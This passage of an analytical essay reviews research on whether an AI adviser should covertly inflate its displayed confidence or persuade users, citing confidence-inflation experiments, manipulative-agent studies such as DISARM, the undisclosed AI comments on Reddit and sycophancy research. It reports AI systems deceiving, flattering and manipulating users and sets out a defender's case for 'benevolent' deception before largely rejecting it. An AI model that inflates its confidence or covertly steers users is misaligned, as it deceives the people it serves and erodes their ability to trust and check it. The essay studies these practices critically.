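| 4 | 56% | 65.6% | +9.6 |
| 5 | 56% | 72.0% | +16.0 |

The published example of a claim with absurd advice, about the noble gases, was true, so at most four of the five such claims were false. Even if all four were false, suspicion alone could produce the whole 17.7-point gain only if accuracy rose by about 30 points on those four and fell by about 30 on the true one. Such a large shift is possible, but suspicion probably explains only part of the gain from absurdities. Suspicion could more easily explain the whole gain from omissions. The published example there, about Van Buren, was false, and if the other four claims were too, a shift of about 13 points would account for the entire gain.

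Whether suspicion helps people outside the experiment depends on how many of the claims they encounter are false. If 80% were true, the shift in the example would lower accuracy from 56% to 46.4%. Someone who became suspicious of everything they read about food would avoid the overnight rice but also throw away a lot of safe food.

### Inflating the displayed confidence

The evidence for inflated confidence is older. Vodrahalli and colleagues carried out their experiments in 2022 and used a formula to change the figure that people saw. If p is the AI's real confidence in the answer it recommends, the formula first converts p into log-odds:

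A = ln(p / (1 − p))

It then stretches and shifts this number and converts it back into a probability:

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

When α = 1 and β = 0, the adviser displays its real confidence. Raising α makes the displayed figure climb faster as real confidence grows, and raising β lifts every figure. Suppose α = 1 and β = 1. A real confidence of 60% has log-odds of about 0.41. Adding 1 gives 1.41, which converts back to about 80%. A real confidence of 90% becomes 96%, and one just above 50% becomes 73%. The formula exaggerates weak advice most, but it never changes which answer the adviser recommends.

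The researchers used their model of how people respond to advice to choose their own values of α and β. The resulting display jumped sharply away from 50%, which suggested to them that people ignore advice unless it seems fairly confident.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, recognising an American city from a photograph, detecting sarcasm in online comments and guessing a person's income bracket from census data. Participants answered first, then saw the advice on the same sliding scale and could change their answer. The advice came from averaging earlier participants' answers, although the researchers presented it as an AI's.

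Among Americans, inflated confidence improved accuracy more than honest confidence did on nearly all the tasks. The researchers then tried the same formula on people in the United Kingdom, using only the painting and city tasks. Final accuracy was higher with inflated confidence, by 8.5 points for paintings, 1.7 points for cities and 5.2 points overall. When the researchers combined the data from both countries, the improvement was statistically significant.

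This is better evidence for the defender than the absurd replies, because the comparison is with honest advice that recommends the same answers. But part of the gain may have come from correcting a false impression the researchers had given. In their standard instructions, they told people that the advice was about 80% accurate, when it was right for 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities. People who relied on it too little may have believed the instructions. Telling them the real accuracy might have helped as much as inflating the advice's confidence.

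In a smaller experiment on paintings, about 25 people saw each version of the display. After the researchers adjusted for differences in people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with honest confidence, 28.5 with the formula, and 29.1 when the adviser displayed the same high confidence on every question. People couldn't use that constant figure to tell which answers to doubt, so inflation seems to help by getting them to follow a good adviser more often rather than by improving their sense of when to follow it.

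Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and that their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. They also note that they did not study how people adapt to an adviser over time. Participants never found out which of their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn that the AI's stated confidence was too high.

### What later studies of displayed confidence found

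Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried a different way of adjusting probabilities for human readers. They drew on prospect theory from behavioural economics, according to which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people respond to a stated 90% as though it were 80%, a forecaster who wants to convey 80% should display 90%. With the setting they chose, a real 60% would appear as about 71% and a real 10% as about 5%.

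In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and decided whether to approve applications. In both tasks, people's decisions followed the adjusted probabilities more closely than honest ones, though their stated trust in the system hardly differed. Correcting the original model's overconfidence without further adjustment did little to change how people acted.

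This supports the view that people given honest probabilities do not automatically act on them sensibly. It does not show that the adjusted figures made anyone more accurate, because Nizri and colleagues measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, not whether the decisions were right. Their aim also differs ethically from simple inflation, because showing someone 71% when the chance is 60% corrects a misunderstanding if it leads them to act as though the chance were 60%. But anyone who wrote down the 71%, or compared it with another forecast, would still have the wrong number.

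People can also learn not to be misled by a distorted figure. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people coloured dots for a second, followed by an AI's guess about which colour was most common and its confidence in that guess. The participants judged whether the guess was right in each of 50 rounds and received feedback after every round.

One group worked with an overconfident AI, whose guesses were more likely right than wrong only when it displayed more than 75% confidence. At first they accepted 62% of its wrong guesses, but by the last ten rounds they accepted only 19%. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 87%, about the same as the 86% reached by people working with an AI whose displayed confidence needed no correction.

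With regular feedback, an inflated figure may soon lose its effect because users learn to read 80% as something lower. The experiment made this unusually easy to learn, since feedback was immediate and the AI's confidence separated right guesses from wrong ones so clearly that a perfect observer could have reached 97% accuracy. People who ask about leftover rice seldom find out whether it would have made them ill, so for them the effect of inflation could last much longer, along with any mistakes it caused.

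### When relying more on an adviser helps

Inflated confidence and persuasive wording can both make people follow an adviser more often. In a task with two possible answers, a simple rule gives the effect on accuracy:

gain = extra reliance × rate of disagreement × (2q − 1)

Extra reliance is the increase in the share of disagreements where the user adopts the AI's answer. The rate of disagreement is how often the user and the AI would give different answers. The remaining term, q, is how often the AI is right when they disagree.

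Following the AI changes the user's answer only when the two disagree. One of them must then be right, because there are only two possible answers. Switching to the AI's answer corrects a mistake with probability q and creates one with probability 1 − q, so the average gain from a switch is 2q − 1.

If people answer 1,000 questions, disagree with the AI on 400 of them and follow it in an extra 20% of those disagreements, they switch to its answer 80 more times.

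- If q = 0.7, 56 switches correct a mistake and 24 create one. People get 32 more answers right, a gain of 3.2 points.
- If q = 0.4, 32 switches correct a mistake and 48 create one. People get 16 fewer answers right, a loss of 1.6 points.

The break-even point is q = 0.5. Below it, the more persuasive the adviser, the more harm it does.

The value of q depends on the user as well as on the AI's overall accuracy. Suppose the rice assistant is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. For a novice who would be right 40% of the time alone, q is about 0.69, so following the assistant more often helps. If the user knows some food science and would be right 70% of the time alone, q is about 0.39, and inflating the figure to 80% would make their answers worse. The assistant usually can't tell which kind of user it is talking to.

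The rule can be simplified, because the rate of disagreement multiplied by 2q − 1 always equals the AI's accuracy minus the user's own accuracy. The benefit of extra reliance is therefore proportional to the AI's lead in accuracy. This fits the data from Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which inflation brought larger gains on the paintings and cities tasks than on incomes and sarcasm. The advice was about 26 points more accurate than unaided people on paintings and 17 points on cities, but only 8 points on incomes and 5 on sarcasm.

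As AI systems improve, their lead in accuracy over most users grows on many kinds of question, which strengthens the case for getting people to rely on them. But an honest statement of the AI's track record can also increase reliance, and it becomes more impressive as the track record improves relative to users' own, so a larger lead does not specifically favour deception. An average can also hide differences between subjects. An assistant with q = 0.7 across all questions might have q = 0.4 on recent events, where its information is out of date.

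The rule assumes that people's reliance on the AI increases equally for good and bad advice. Ideally, it would increase only when the AI was right. If people instead become less selective, the gain can disappear even when the AI is clearly more accurate than they are. With q = 0.7, a rise of about 23 points in reliance on wrong answers cancels out a 10-point rise in reliance on right ones.

### More persuasion without more accuracy

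Something like this may have happened in a recent experiment. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Some saw only the predictions, while others also saw explanations that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

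None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy, but people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation. The increase was only marginally significant with mildly persuasive explanations and tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

A further analysis suggested why greater reliance had not improved the answers. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at recognising when to reject it. People who also saw explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. About 23% of people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive, compared with 31% when they were neutral, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

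The model was arguing for its own prediction, so these explanations were not deceptive, and the experiment does not rule out a benefit from deception. But it is evidence against the assumption that a reasonably accurate adviser can improve people's answers just by being more persuasive. It also suggests that a company should measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately, because it could otherwise mistake a rise in total reliance for success when accuracy has stayed the same.

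### Persuasion towards the wrong answer

The effect of persuasion also depends on what the persuader wants people to believe. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people, most of whom took a ten-question quiz and could earn money for correct answers. Some took it alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. That answer was wrong on about half the questions.

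People chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that instead. Human persuaders, who were paid for success, got people to choose those answers 85.1% and 35.4% of the time. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, people were more accurate when Claude argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders' influence did not.

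People became more accurate when a persuasive AI argued for the truth, and a defender of covert influence could cite that half of the result. But the researchers knew the answers and told Claude which one to support. A deployed adviser has to work out the answer itself, and it can be just as persuasive when it gets the answer wrong.

Explanations can make an AI's incorrect verdicts more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated how true various statements were, then rated them again after seeing an AI's assessment. Some people saw only a verdict of "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason. On news headlines, an incorrect verdict moved people's beliefs in the wrong direction, and adding a deceptive explanation moved them further. Deceptive explanations also changed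 people's ratings more than honest ones did.

People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deception. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. But people found false headlines less believable when the explanation did not logically support its conclusion.

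Researchers can be wrong about what is true. In a separate set of trivia questions, Danry and colleagues classed "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The mistake doesn't affect the results for headlines, but any developer who plans to steer users towards the truth risks making a similar one, because someone has to decide beforehand what is true.

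Covert steering also affects practical choices. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one option the researchers considered best and three harmful ones, such as buying something excessive or responding to a conflict with self-blame. Some consulted an assistant that tried to help them, and others consulted one that secretly tried to lead them towards a harmful option.

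In the emotional decisions, 42.3% of choices shifted towards a harmful option with the manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. The financial figures are less certain because the paper's abstract reports 62.3% against 35.8%, while its results section reports 61.4% against 28.3%. An assistant that was also given a list of established psychological tactics was no more effective at producing harmful shifts than one given only the hidden aim. Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful, so users' satisfaction would have been a poor warning of manipulation.

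Shen and colleagues found a similar effect on beliefs. When the chatbot had a hidden aim, the odds that a person would shift towards the harmful belief were about twice as high if that aim was harmful. Beliefs moved by an average of almost 16 points on a 100-point scale, counting movement in either direction. The automatic methods they tested for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion were almost useless for predicting how far a person's belief would move. Developers therefore need to measure a persuasion pattern's effect on people directly, because running its wording through such a detector cannot show that it is harmless.

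The researchers deliberately aimed the manipulative assistants at bad outcomes, so these results don't show that covert influence must be harmful. But anyone who defends covert persuasion by citing evidence that AI can change people's minds has to accept this evidence too. Persuasion only makes users more likely to accept whatever the adviser recommends. The gain in accuracy comes from the adviser having the right answer and aiming to lead the user to it.

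### Whether honest advice does as well

In the experiment by Sabouri and colleagues, step-by-step explanation produced a larger gain than any deceptive pattern for which they give a figure. Participants took about 12 seconds longer per claim than with plain advice, but they said the explanations made them think. The reasoning about old weapons and materials in the Great Wall explanation would also help readers with a question about a medieval castle. The claims differed between patterns, so the ranking is uncertain, but nothing in the results suggests that people had to be deceived to improve.

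But not all honest methods work. Of the patterns that differed significantly from plain advice, the probing questions added the most time, and they did not improve accuracy. People who could not answer them were no better off than before.

Explanations can also add nothing to a plain answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer.

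Explanations then made people more confident but no more accurate. The AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, and the researchers had told participants this. People would probably have done much better by copying its answers.

Two honest ways of informing people left them relying too little on a better-informed source. By the break-even rule, any extra reliance would have helped them, so results like this tempt developers to inflate an AI's confidence. But this result shows only that those two methods fell short, and there are other honest methods to try.

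One approach is to make users' confidence in themselves more accurate. People often reject good advice because they overrate their own first answer. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes an experiment in which people received feedback to help them match their confidence to how often they were right. The feedback worked and did not make the task less pleasant, although it took extra time. People who received no feedback rated their confidence as more appropriate than the others rated theirs, but it was actually the least appropriate.

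People could also practise with the adviser. In the study by Li and Steyvers, people whose AI was neither overconfident nor underconfident improved from 62% to 86% over the 50 rounds, and a session typically took about nine minutes. They learned when to accept the AI's guesses and when to reject them, which people cannot learn from a confidence figure that is always inflated. An assistant could similarly offer a few practice questions about food safety, showing its real confidence and then the correct answers.

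Even where inflation helps, most of the improvement may come from the advice itself. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' small experiment on paintings, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 79.2% among people who saw honest confidence, and from 69.9% to 82.7% among those who saw inflated confidence. On these figures, which are not adjusted for people's first answers, honest advice brought a gain of about ten points and inflation added fewer than three.

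A fair test of deception would give both groups the same information and rotate the claims so that each one appeared with every pattern. Half the claims would be true, and the researchers would report accuracy on true and false claims separately. They would also test people again later without the assistant to see whether they had learned anything. For the rice, the researchers should compare the inflated 80% with the best honest answer the developers can write, which would state a confidence of 60%, give the assistant's record on similar questions, and explain that reheating does not destroy the toxin.

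## What happens to trust when users find out

A covert method can improve a user's answers only while the user keeps consulting the adviser. Most experiments on accuracy end before anyone can find out about the method and react to it. Outside the laboratory, people who discover that an adviser deceived them may stop consulting it, doubt the true things it told them, or become wary of other advisers that have done nothing wrong.

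### Ability, goodwill and integrity

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, treat trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects the other party to behave well. An influential model from management research, which Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995, divides that expectation into three parts:

- Ability: the other party knows the subject and does the job competently.
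- Goodwill, or benevolence: the other party wants things to go well for the person who relies on it.
- Integrity: the other party keeps to principles that this person accepts, such as telling the truth.

The company knew that the estimate was 60%, so users who discover that the rice assistant's 80% was inflated have reason to doubt mainly the company's integrity. If the assistant had just been wrong about the toxin, they would have reason to doubt its ability instead. The discovery is also weaker evidence against the company's goodwill, since a company might inflate the figure out of concern for users' health. But users have only the company's word for that, which they now have less reason to trust. Trust in the assistant's ability should fall least, but it will still fall somewhat, because users judged that ability partly by how sure the assistant sounded.

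The distinction affects how people respond to apologies and denials. Schweitzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004), in which participants played a manager and watched a videotaped interview with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. Participants trusted the candidate more after an apology if she was accused of incompetence, but more after a denial if she was accused of a breach of integrity. Apologising for a mistake suggests that the person will take more care, whereas apologising for dishonesty confirms that the person is dishonest.

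This gives a company that has deceived its users an incentive to deny it, or to call the inflated figure a bug. A denial would be risky, since the company's own records would contain both the 60% and the 80%.

### Repairing trust after a lie

Schweitzer and colleagues tested whether trust recovers after a lie. They had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a game with what they thought was the same partner. In each round the player received $6 and could keep it or pass it on. If the player passed it on, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The experiment itself deceived the players, because the partner did not exist. Every player learned that the partner had returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each round after that.

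Before each of the first two rounds, half the players also received a written message promising to return $12. Both groups experienced the same selfish behaviour, but only one had been lied to. Before the third round, players received a promise of good behaviour, an apology, both or neither.

The lies worked at first, making players an estimated 35 percentage points more likely to pass the money in the second round. In the third round, among players who received no promise or apology, those who had heard a lie and those who had not were about equally unwilling to pass. The groups diverged only once the partner began to behave well, because the lie weakened the effect of that good conduct. Players who had not heard a lie started passing again, while those who had were 15 points less likely to do so in the fourth round, 30 points in the fifth and 36 in the sixth. Using their model, the researchers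 estimate a long-term gap of 37 points.

Deception also weakened later promises. For players who had not been deceived, a promise to return $9 every round made passing 58 points more likely in the third round. Deception reduced that benefit by 51 points, to almost nothing. The apology had no significant effect in either group, though it was a rather poor one that expressed regret for "taking so much" and did not mention the lie.

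The comparison is between selfishness and selfishness with a lie, so it does not directly show how people respond to an honest error. The long-term figure is an extrapolation from a few rounds. When trust is broken may also matter. Ohio State News' *Restoring trust harder when it is broken early in relationship* reports another game, in which a computer partner let every player down twice. Players let down in the first two rounds cooperated less than 70% of the time in the last ten rounds, while those let down after ten rounds of good behavior cooperated more than 90% of the time at the end.

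That might encourage a company whose users have relied on it for years. But the players could see that their partner had cooperated for ten rounds, whereas someone who discovers after two years that the assistant inflates its figures learns that it may have been doing so since the first day.

An AI adviser also has fewer ways to win back trust than the partner in Schweitzer and colleagues' game, where players could count the $9 they got back. If a company promises to show only real estimates from now on, its next estimate of 80% will look exactly like the last one, so users will need outside evidence that the company is keeping its promise.

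### The DISARM experiment

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, studied people who learned during a conversation that an AI was manipulating them. They analysed data from 488 people in the United States. Each participant chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with an AI agent for at least seven messages. The agent had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions.

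Of the 488 participants, 250 saw an ordinary conversation and 238 used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure it had just used (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Users could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve. They could also view a summary of the whole conversation.

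The interface could do this because the agent recorded its tactic and aim before writing each reply. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its answers hardly matched those of human judges. Without the developer's cooperation, then, a real user will seldom get such precise information about an adviser.

Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Those without disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting, while those with disclosures moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs.

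The disclosures also changed how people saw the agent. These are average ratings from 1 to 7, with the size of the difference in standard deviations:

| Rating of the agent | No disclosure | Live disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| Had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
| Sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 | −0.76 |
| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |

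As the three-part model predicts, people who knew about the manipulation thought much worse of the agent's ethics and intentions, while their opinion of its capability fell somewhat less. But ratings of "reliable" fell nearly as far as ratings of "ethical". People do not seem to consider an adviser reliable just because it is knowledgeable. Their intention to act on at least some of the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.23, so some people were still prepared to use advice from an agent they thought unethical.

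### After the debriefing

At the end, Smith and colleagues told both groups that they had instructed the agent to manipulate people, and revealed its aim. Participants without disclosures, who were hearing this for the first time, lowered their rating of the advice's accuracy from 4.91 to 3.93 and their intention to act on it from 4.24 to 3.63. Participants with disclosures already knew some of this, and their accuracy rating fell from 3.76 to 3.15.

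People who found out late still judged the advice more favourably than people who found out during the conversation. Even after learning that the agent had been working against them, they rated the advice's helpfulness at 4.09, slightly above the middle of the scale. This makes debriefing a weak remedy for covert influence, because people seem to keep some of their good opinion of an adviser after they learn that it manipulated them.

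Smith and colleagues also asked about AI assistants in general, before the conversation and again after the debriefing:

| Belief about AI assistants in general | No disclosure | Live disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
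| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

All of these declines are statistically significant except the one from 4.60 to 4.54. Belief in honesty fell most in both groups, by half a point or slightly more. Only people who had watched the tactics in use showed a clear drop in belief in goodwill. One manipulative agent therefore made people trust a whole class of products less, including those of unrelated companies.

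No group in the experiment talked to an honest agent, so the experiment cannot rule out that an alarming notice and a series of tags would have lowered trust in any agent. It also cannot show how much general trust in AI would have changed after an ordinary conversation followed by questions about trust. After the debriefing, the researchers repeated the questions about advice but not those about ethics, sincerity and capability, so the first table describes people who found out gradually rather than all at once.

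The agent was also trying to harm the people it advised, so when they called it unethical, they may have been reacting to its harmful aim, its hidden methods or both. Defenders of covert influence could say that users would much more readily forgive a trick that had kept them from food poisoning.

### Deception that helped

To test this, researchers would need to let an adviser covertly improve people's answers, tell them how it did so, and see whether they came back. An experiment by Shen and colleagues included some of these elements. Some of its agents had a hidden aim that was good for the user, such as supporting a lonely person's independence. Once participants knew the aim, the researchers asked whether it was morally wrong, but not whether participants would trust the agent again.

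Research on lies between people gives a better idea of what might happen. Levine's *Prosocial Lies* found that lies that benefit the other person can increase trust in the liar's goodwill. People who experienced or observed such lies were more willing to hand over money in a trust game. The liar's intentions mattered far more than the deception itself. So the defender is partly right, because people distinguish a kind lie from a selfish one.

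However, the same lies reduced trust in the liar's integrity. Levine measured this with a different game, in which players choose whether to rely on what someone tells them or verify it. Levine explains that people may expect a kind liar to be helpful in future but are less likely to believe what the liar says. A friendship can survive this loss of trust quite well, since friends do much besides inform one another. The loss is more damaging for an adviser, because users can benefit from its goodwill only if they believe what it tells them.

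People judge a lie more harshly when the liar has to guess what they want. Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* gives the example of an oncologist who sugarcoats a prognosis. The lie clearly serves the patient's wishes if the patient has asked to hear bad news gently, but it is paternalistic if the oncologist merely assumes this. The inflated 80% is also paternalistic, because the company assumed that users would rather be right more often than know the real estimate.

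In *Paternalistic lies*, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg report seven studies with 2,260 people. People who were lied to appreciated lies that were unequivocally better for them than honesty, but penalised paternalistic ones. They thought paternalistic liars lacked good intentions, violated their autonomy and misjudged their preferences. They objected even when the lie got them the outcome they preferred. Liars who explained that they had meant well repaired only some of the damage.

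This is the most direct evidence against the hope that users will forgive a deception because it worked. But it concerns lies between people, mostly about what someone would want. Users might be less offended when a machine misleads them about a plain fact and turns out to be right. They might also be more offended, because an oncologist softens bad news for one patient, whereas a company would be deceiving all its users as a matter of policy.

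In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard had people drive a friend to hospital in a simulation. A robot assistant falsely said that it had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. When people then asked why it had given them false information, the robot gave one of several replies, none of which fully restored trust. The most effective was a simple apology in which the robot did not admit to lying, perhaps because people took the false warning for a malfunction. When the robot did admit to lying, the most effective reply was that it had lied to stop the driver from being reckless.

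An honest explanation therefore seems to help, but not as much as letting people believe that the machine made a mistake. This fits the finding about the job candidate, since people forgive an error more readily than a lie. It also gives a company that wants to keep its users an incentive to deceive them again by passing off the first deception as a mistake.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

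On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In 2025 its moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly used AI to write replies there. The AI Incident Database reproduces the announcement, *META* (2025). The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the researchers' accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, and that the forum had over 3.8 million members.

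The accounts did not reveal that an AI had written the comments or that readers were part of an experiment. Some also claimed false identities, including a survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To tailor the arguments, a second language model inferred people's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers had told the university's ethics commission that they would use arguments based on values. According to the moderators, the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the commission again.

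The researchers said that the subject's importance to society justified breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. They claimed the study would produce knowledge about AI persuasion, but did not claim it would leave the people they deceived with more accurate opinions. Their case for covert influence was therefore weaker than the one the rice company could make.

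The researchers told the moderators about the experiment themselves, as part of their approved plan. The moderators filed a complaint, demanded an apology and asked the university to advise against publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with online communities. At first it also defended publication, saying that the project had yielded important insights and posed minimal risks. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that after Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action, the university told reporters that the results would not be published.

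Nobody measured trust in the forum before and after, but the reaction fits the research on paternalistic lies. The university thought the small risk of harm answered the complaint. The moderators considered that risk irrelevant, because people had come to the forum to argue with other people and nobody had asked them whether they wanted anything else. The deception also hurt honest members, because people who read a painful personal story there now have some reason to wonder whether an AI invented it, even when the story is true.

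### AI-assisted messages at Koko

Koko runs an online service where volunteers send supportive messages to people in distress. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received messages written with the help of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Volunteers could ask the model for a draft, then edit it or send it unchanged. Morris said that people rated these messages higher than those written by humans alone and that response times had fallen by half.

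Koko had nevertheless withdrawn the feature. Morris said the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped to write them, because simulated empathy felt empty. Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without their knowledge, and they condemned it. Morris then told reporters that these readers had misunderstood. He said that recipients had seen a note disclosing that a bot had helped with the message, and that the "people" who found the empathy empty were Koko's own team.

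The case is a poor example of a hidden benefit disappearing on discovery, though it is often cited as proof. If Morris's later account is right, nothing essential was hidden from the recipients, and they liked the messages even though they could have read the note. The reaction to the announcement still shows how quickly outsiders can assume the worst. The announcement presented the experiment as a success with users, but critics mostly wanted to know whether those users had agreed to it.

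### How likely discovery has to be

A simple model shows how discovery can reverse a gain in accuracy. Suppose someone will consult an adviser 100 times. Honest advice makes them 15 percentage points more likely to be right on each question, so they can expect 15 extra correct answers. If they never find out about the covert methods, those methods raise the gain to 18 points, or 18 extra correct answers.

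Now let p be the chance that they discover the deception on any given use, after which they never consult the adviser again. The chance that they are still using it on the second occasion is 1 − p, on the third (1 − p)², and so on. Adding these up for all 100 occasions gives the number of uses they can expect to make, and each is worth 0.18 of a correct answer:

expected extra correct answers = 0.18 × (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰) / p

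| Chance of discovery per use | Chance of discovery within 100 uses | Expected uses | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 63% | 63 | 11.4 |
| 0.38% | 32% | 83 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 95 | 17.1 |

Covert advice does better than honest advice only if the chance of discovery is below about 0.38% per use, or one use in 260. It does better at 0.1%, for example, but worse at 1%.

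There is little evidence about which detection rate is realistic. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, participants commented on assistants that were secretly trying to steer them. Between 8% and 29% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted, depending on the task and the assistant. Rates like that would be ruinous for covert advice. But those assistants pushed people towards bad choices over a whole conversation, and participants may have noticed something odd without discovering the deception. An inflated percentage leaves no such signs, so a user would probably learn about it only from a leak, an audit or a journalist.

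A published discovery affects all users at once. Suppose 10,000 people each ask the assistant one question a day, and each question has a one-in-a-million chance of leading someone to uncover the practice and publish it. The chance of exposure on any day is then about 1%. If exposure drives all the users away, each can expect only 11.4 extra correct answers over 100 days, even though almost none of them would have noticed the practice themselves.

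Covert advice also does worse relative to honest advice the longer people use it. At a discovery rate of 0.1%, it is ahead after 100 uses but falls behind after about 380. Over 1,000 uses, it yields about 114 extra correct answers, compared with 150 from honest advice. Covert methods are therefore better suited to an adviser that people consult a few times than to one they rely on for years.

Some of the assumptions are too harsh. In the DISARM experiment, people's intention to act on the advice fell after they found out, but not to the bottom of the scale. Users who leave may also find another adviser. At a discovery rate of 1%, covert advice comes out ahead if the users who leave get more than about 9.8 points per question from whatever they do next, and an honest competitor would give them 15. The company would then be relying on its competitors to be more honest than it was, and on users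 still being willing to trust those competitors.

Other assumptions are too favorable to deception. In the model, people keep every correct belief they gained before the discovery, but participants in the DISARM experiment rated the advice as less accurate once they knew about the manipulation. Someone who learns that the 80% figure was false may decide that the warning about reheated rice was false too. If users abandon everything the adviser taught them, the expected gain falls to 6.6 correct answers at a discovery rate of 1%, though it is still 16.3 at 0.1%. The assumed three-point advantage over honest advice is also generous, since few experiments have found any.

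### A benefit that depends on secrecy

The model may seem to reduce the ethics of covert influence to the practical question of whether the secret is safe enough. But by that standard, a company could do users more good by hiding its deception better than by ending it. At a discovery rate of 1%, for example, covert advice yields 11.4 extra correct answers over 100 uses. Switching to honest advice would add another 3.6, while keeping the covert method and reducing the discovery rate to 0.1% would add 5.7.

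The company could then describe almost any form of secrecy as a service to its users. It could refuse outside audits, require its staff to stay silent, and design the inflated figures so that nobody could detect them in a sample of answers. Each measure would raise the expected number of correct answers, but it would also make it harder to check that the number had risen, or to notice if the company began using the same technique to sell something.

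The company also can't easily estimate p, the chance that users find out. It can run a trial to measure how often users notice a trick, but not to measure how likely an employee is to tell a newspaper about it in three years. If the estimate is too low, users suffer most of the harm, because they lose or discard useful advice. Honest advice has risks too, since people also leave advisers that make mistakes, but its benefits don't depend on hiding anything from users.

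A critic of covert influence should not rely too heavily on the model. If the only objection were that users might find out, there would be no objection to deception that was certain to stay secret. The arguments from respect and from the adviser's role apply even when p is zero, because a user who never discovers the inflated figure keeps trusting the adviser and has no chance to object.

### When people ought to trust less

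Trust in an AI adviser is valuable only when the adviser deserves it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people had more trust in a sycophantic model, one that flatters and agrees with them. They rated it higher on both competence and integrity. But because its validation risked worsening their judgement and behaviour, users like these would be better off trusting it less.

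*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a small correction of this kind. A banner labelling an AI as sycophantic lowered people's trust in its morals by 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. Trust was more misplaced among the DISARM participants who received no disclosures. Before the debriefing, they rated a manipulative agent 5.02 out of 7 on average for good intentions, while participants who received disclosures gave lower, more accurate ratings.

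Distrust can also go too far. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) examined a machine interface's use of deception meant to benefit people. It found that people who knew deception was possible trusted the interface less whether or not it deceived them, so they doubted true messages as well as false ones. It is harder to say whether the DISARM participants went too far when they lowered their opinion of AI assistants in general. They had learned that an ordinary language model will manipulate people if instructed to, which is relevant to other assistants built on such models.

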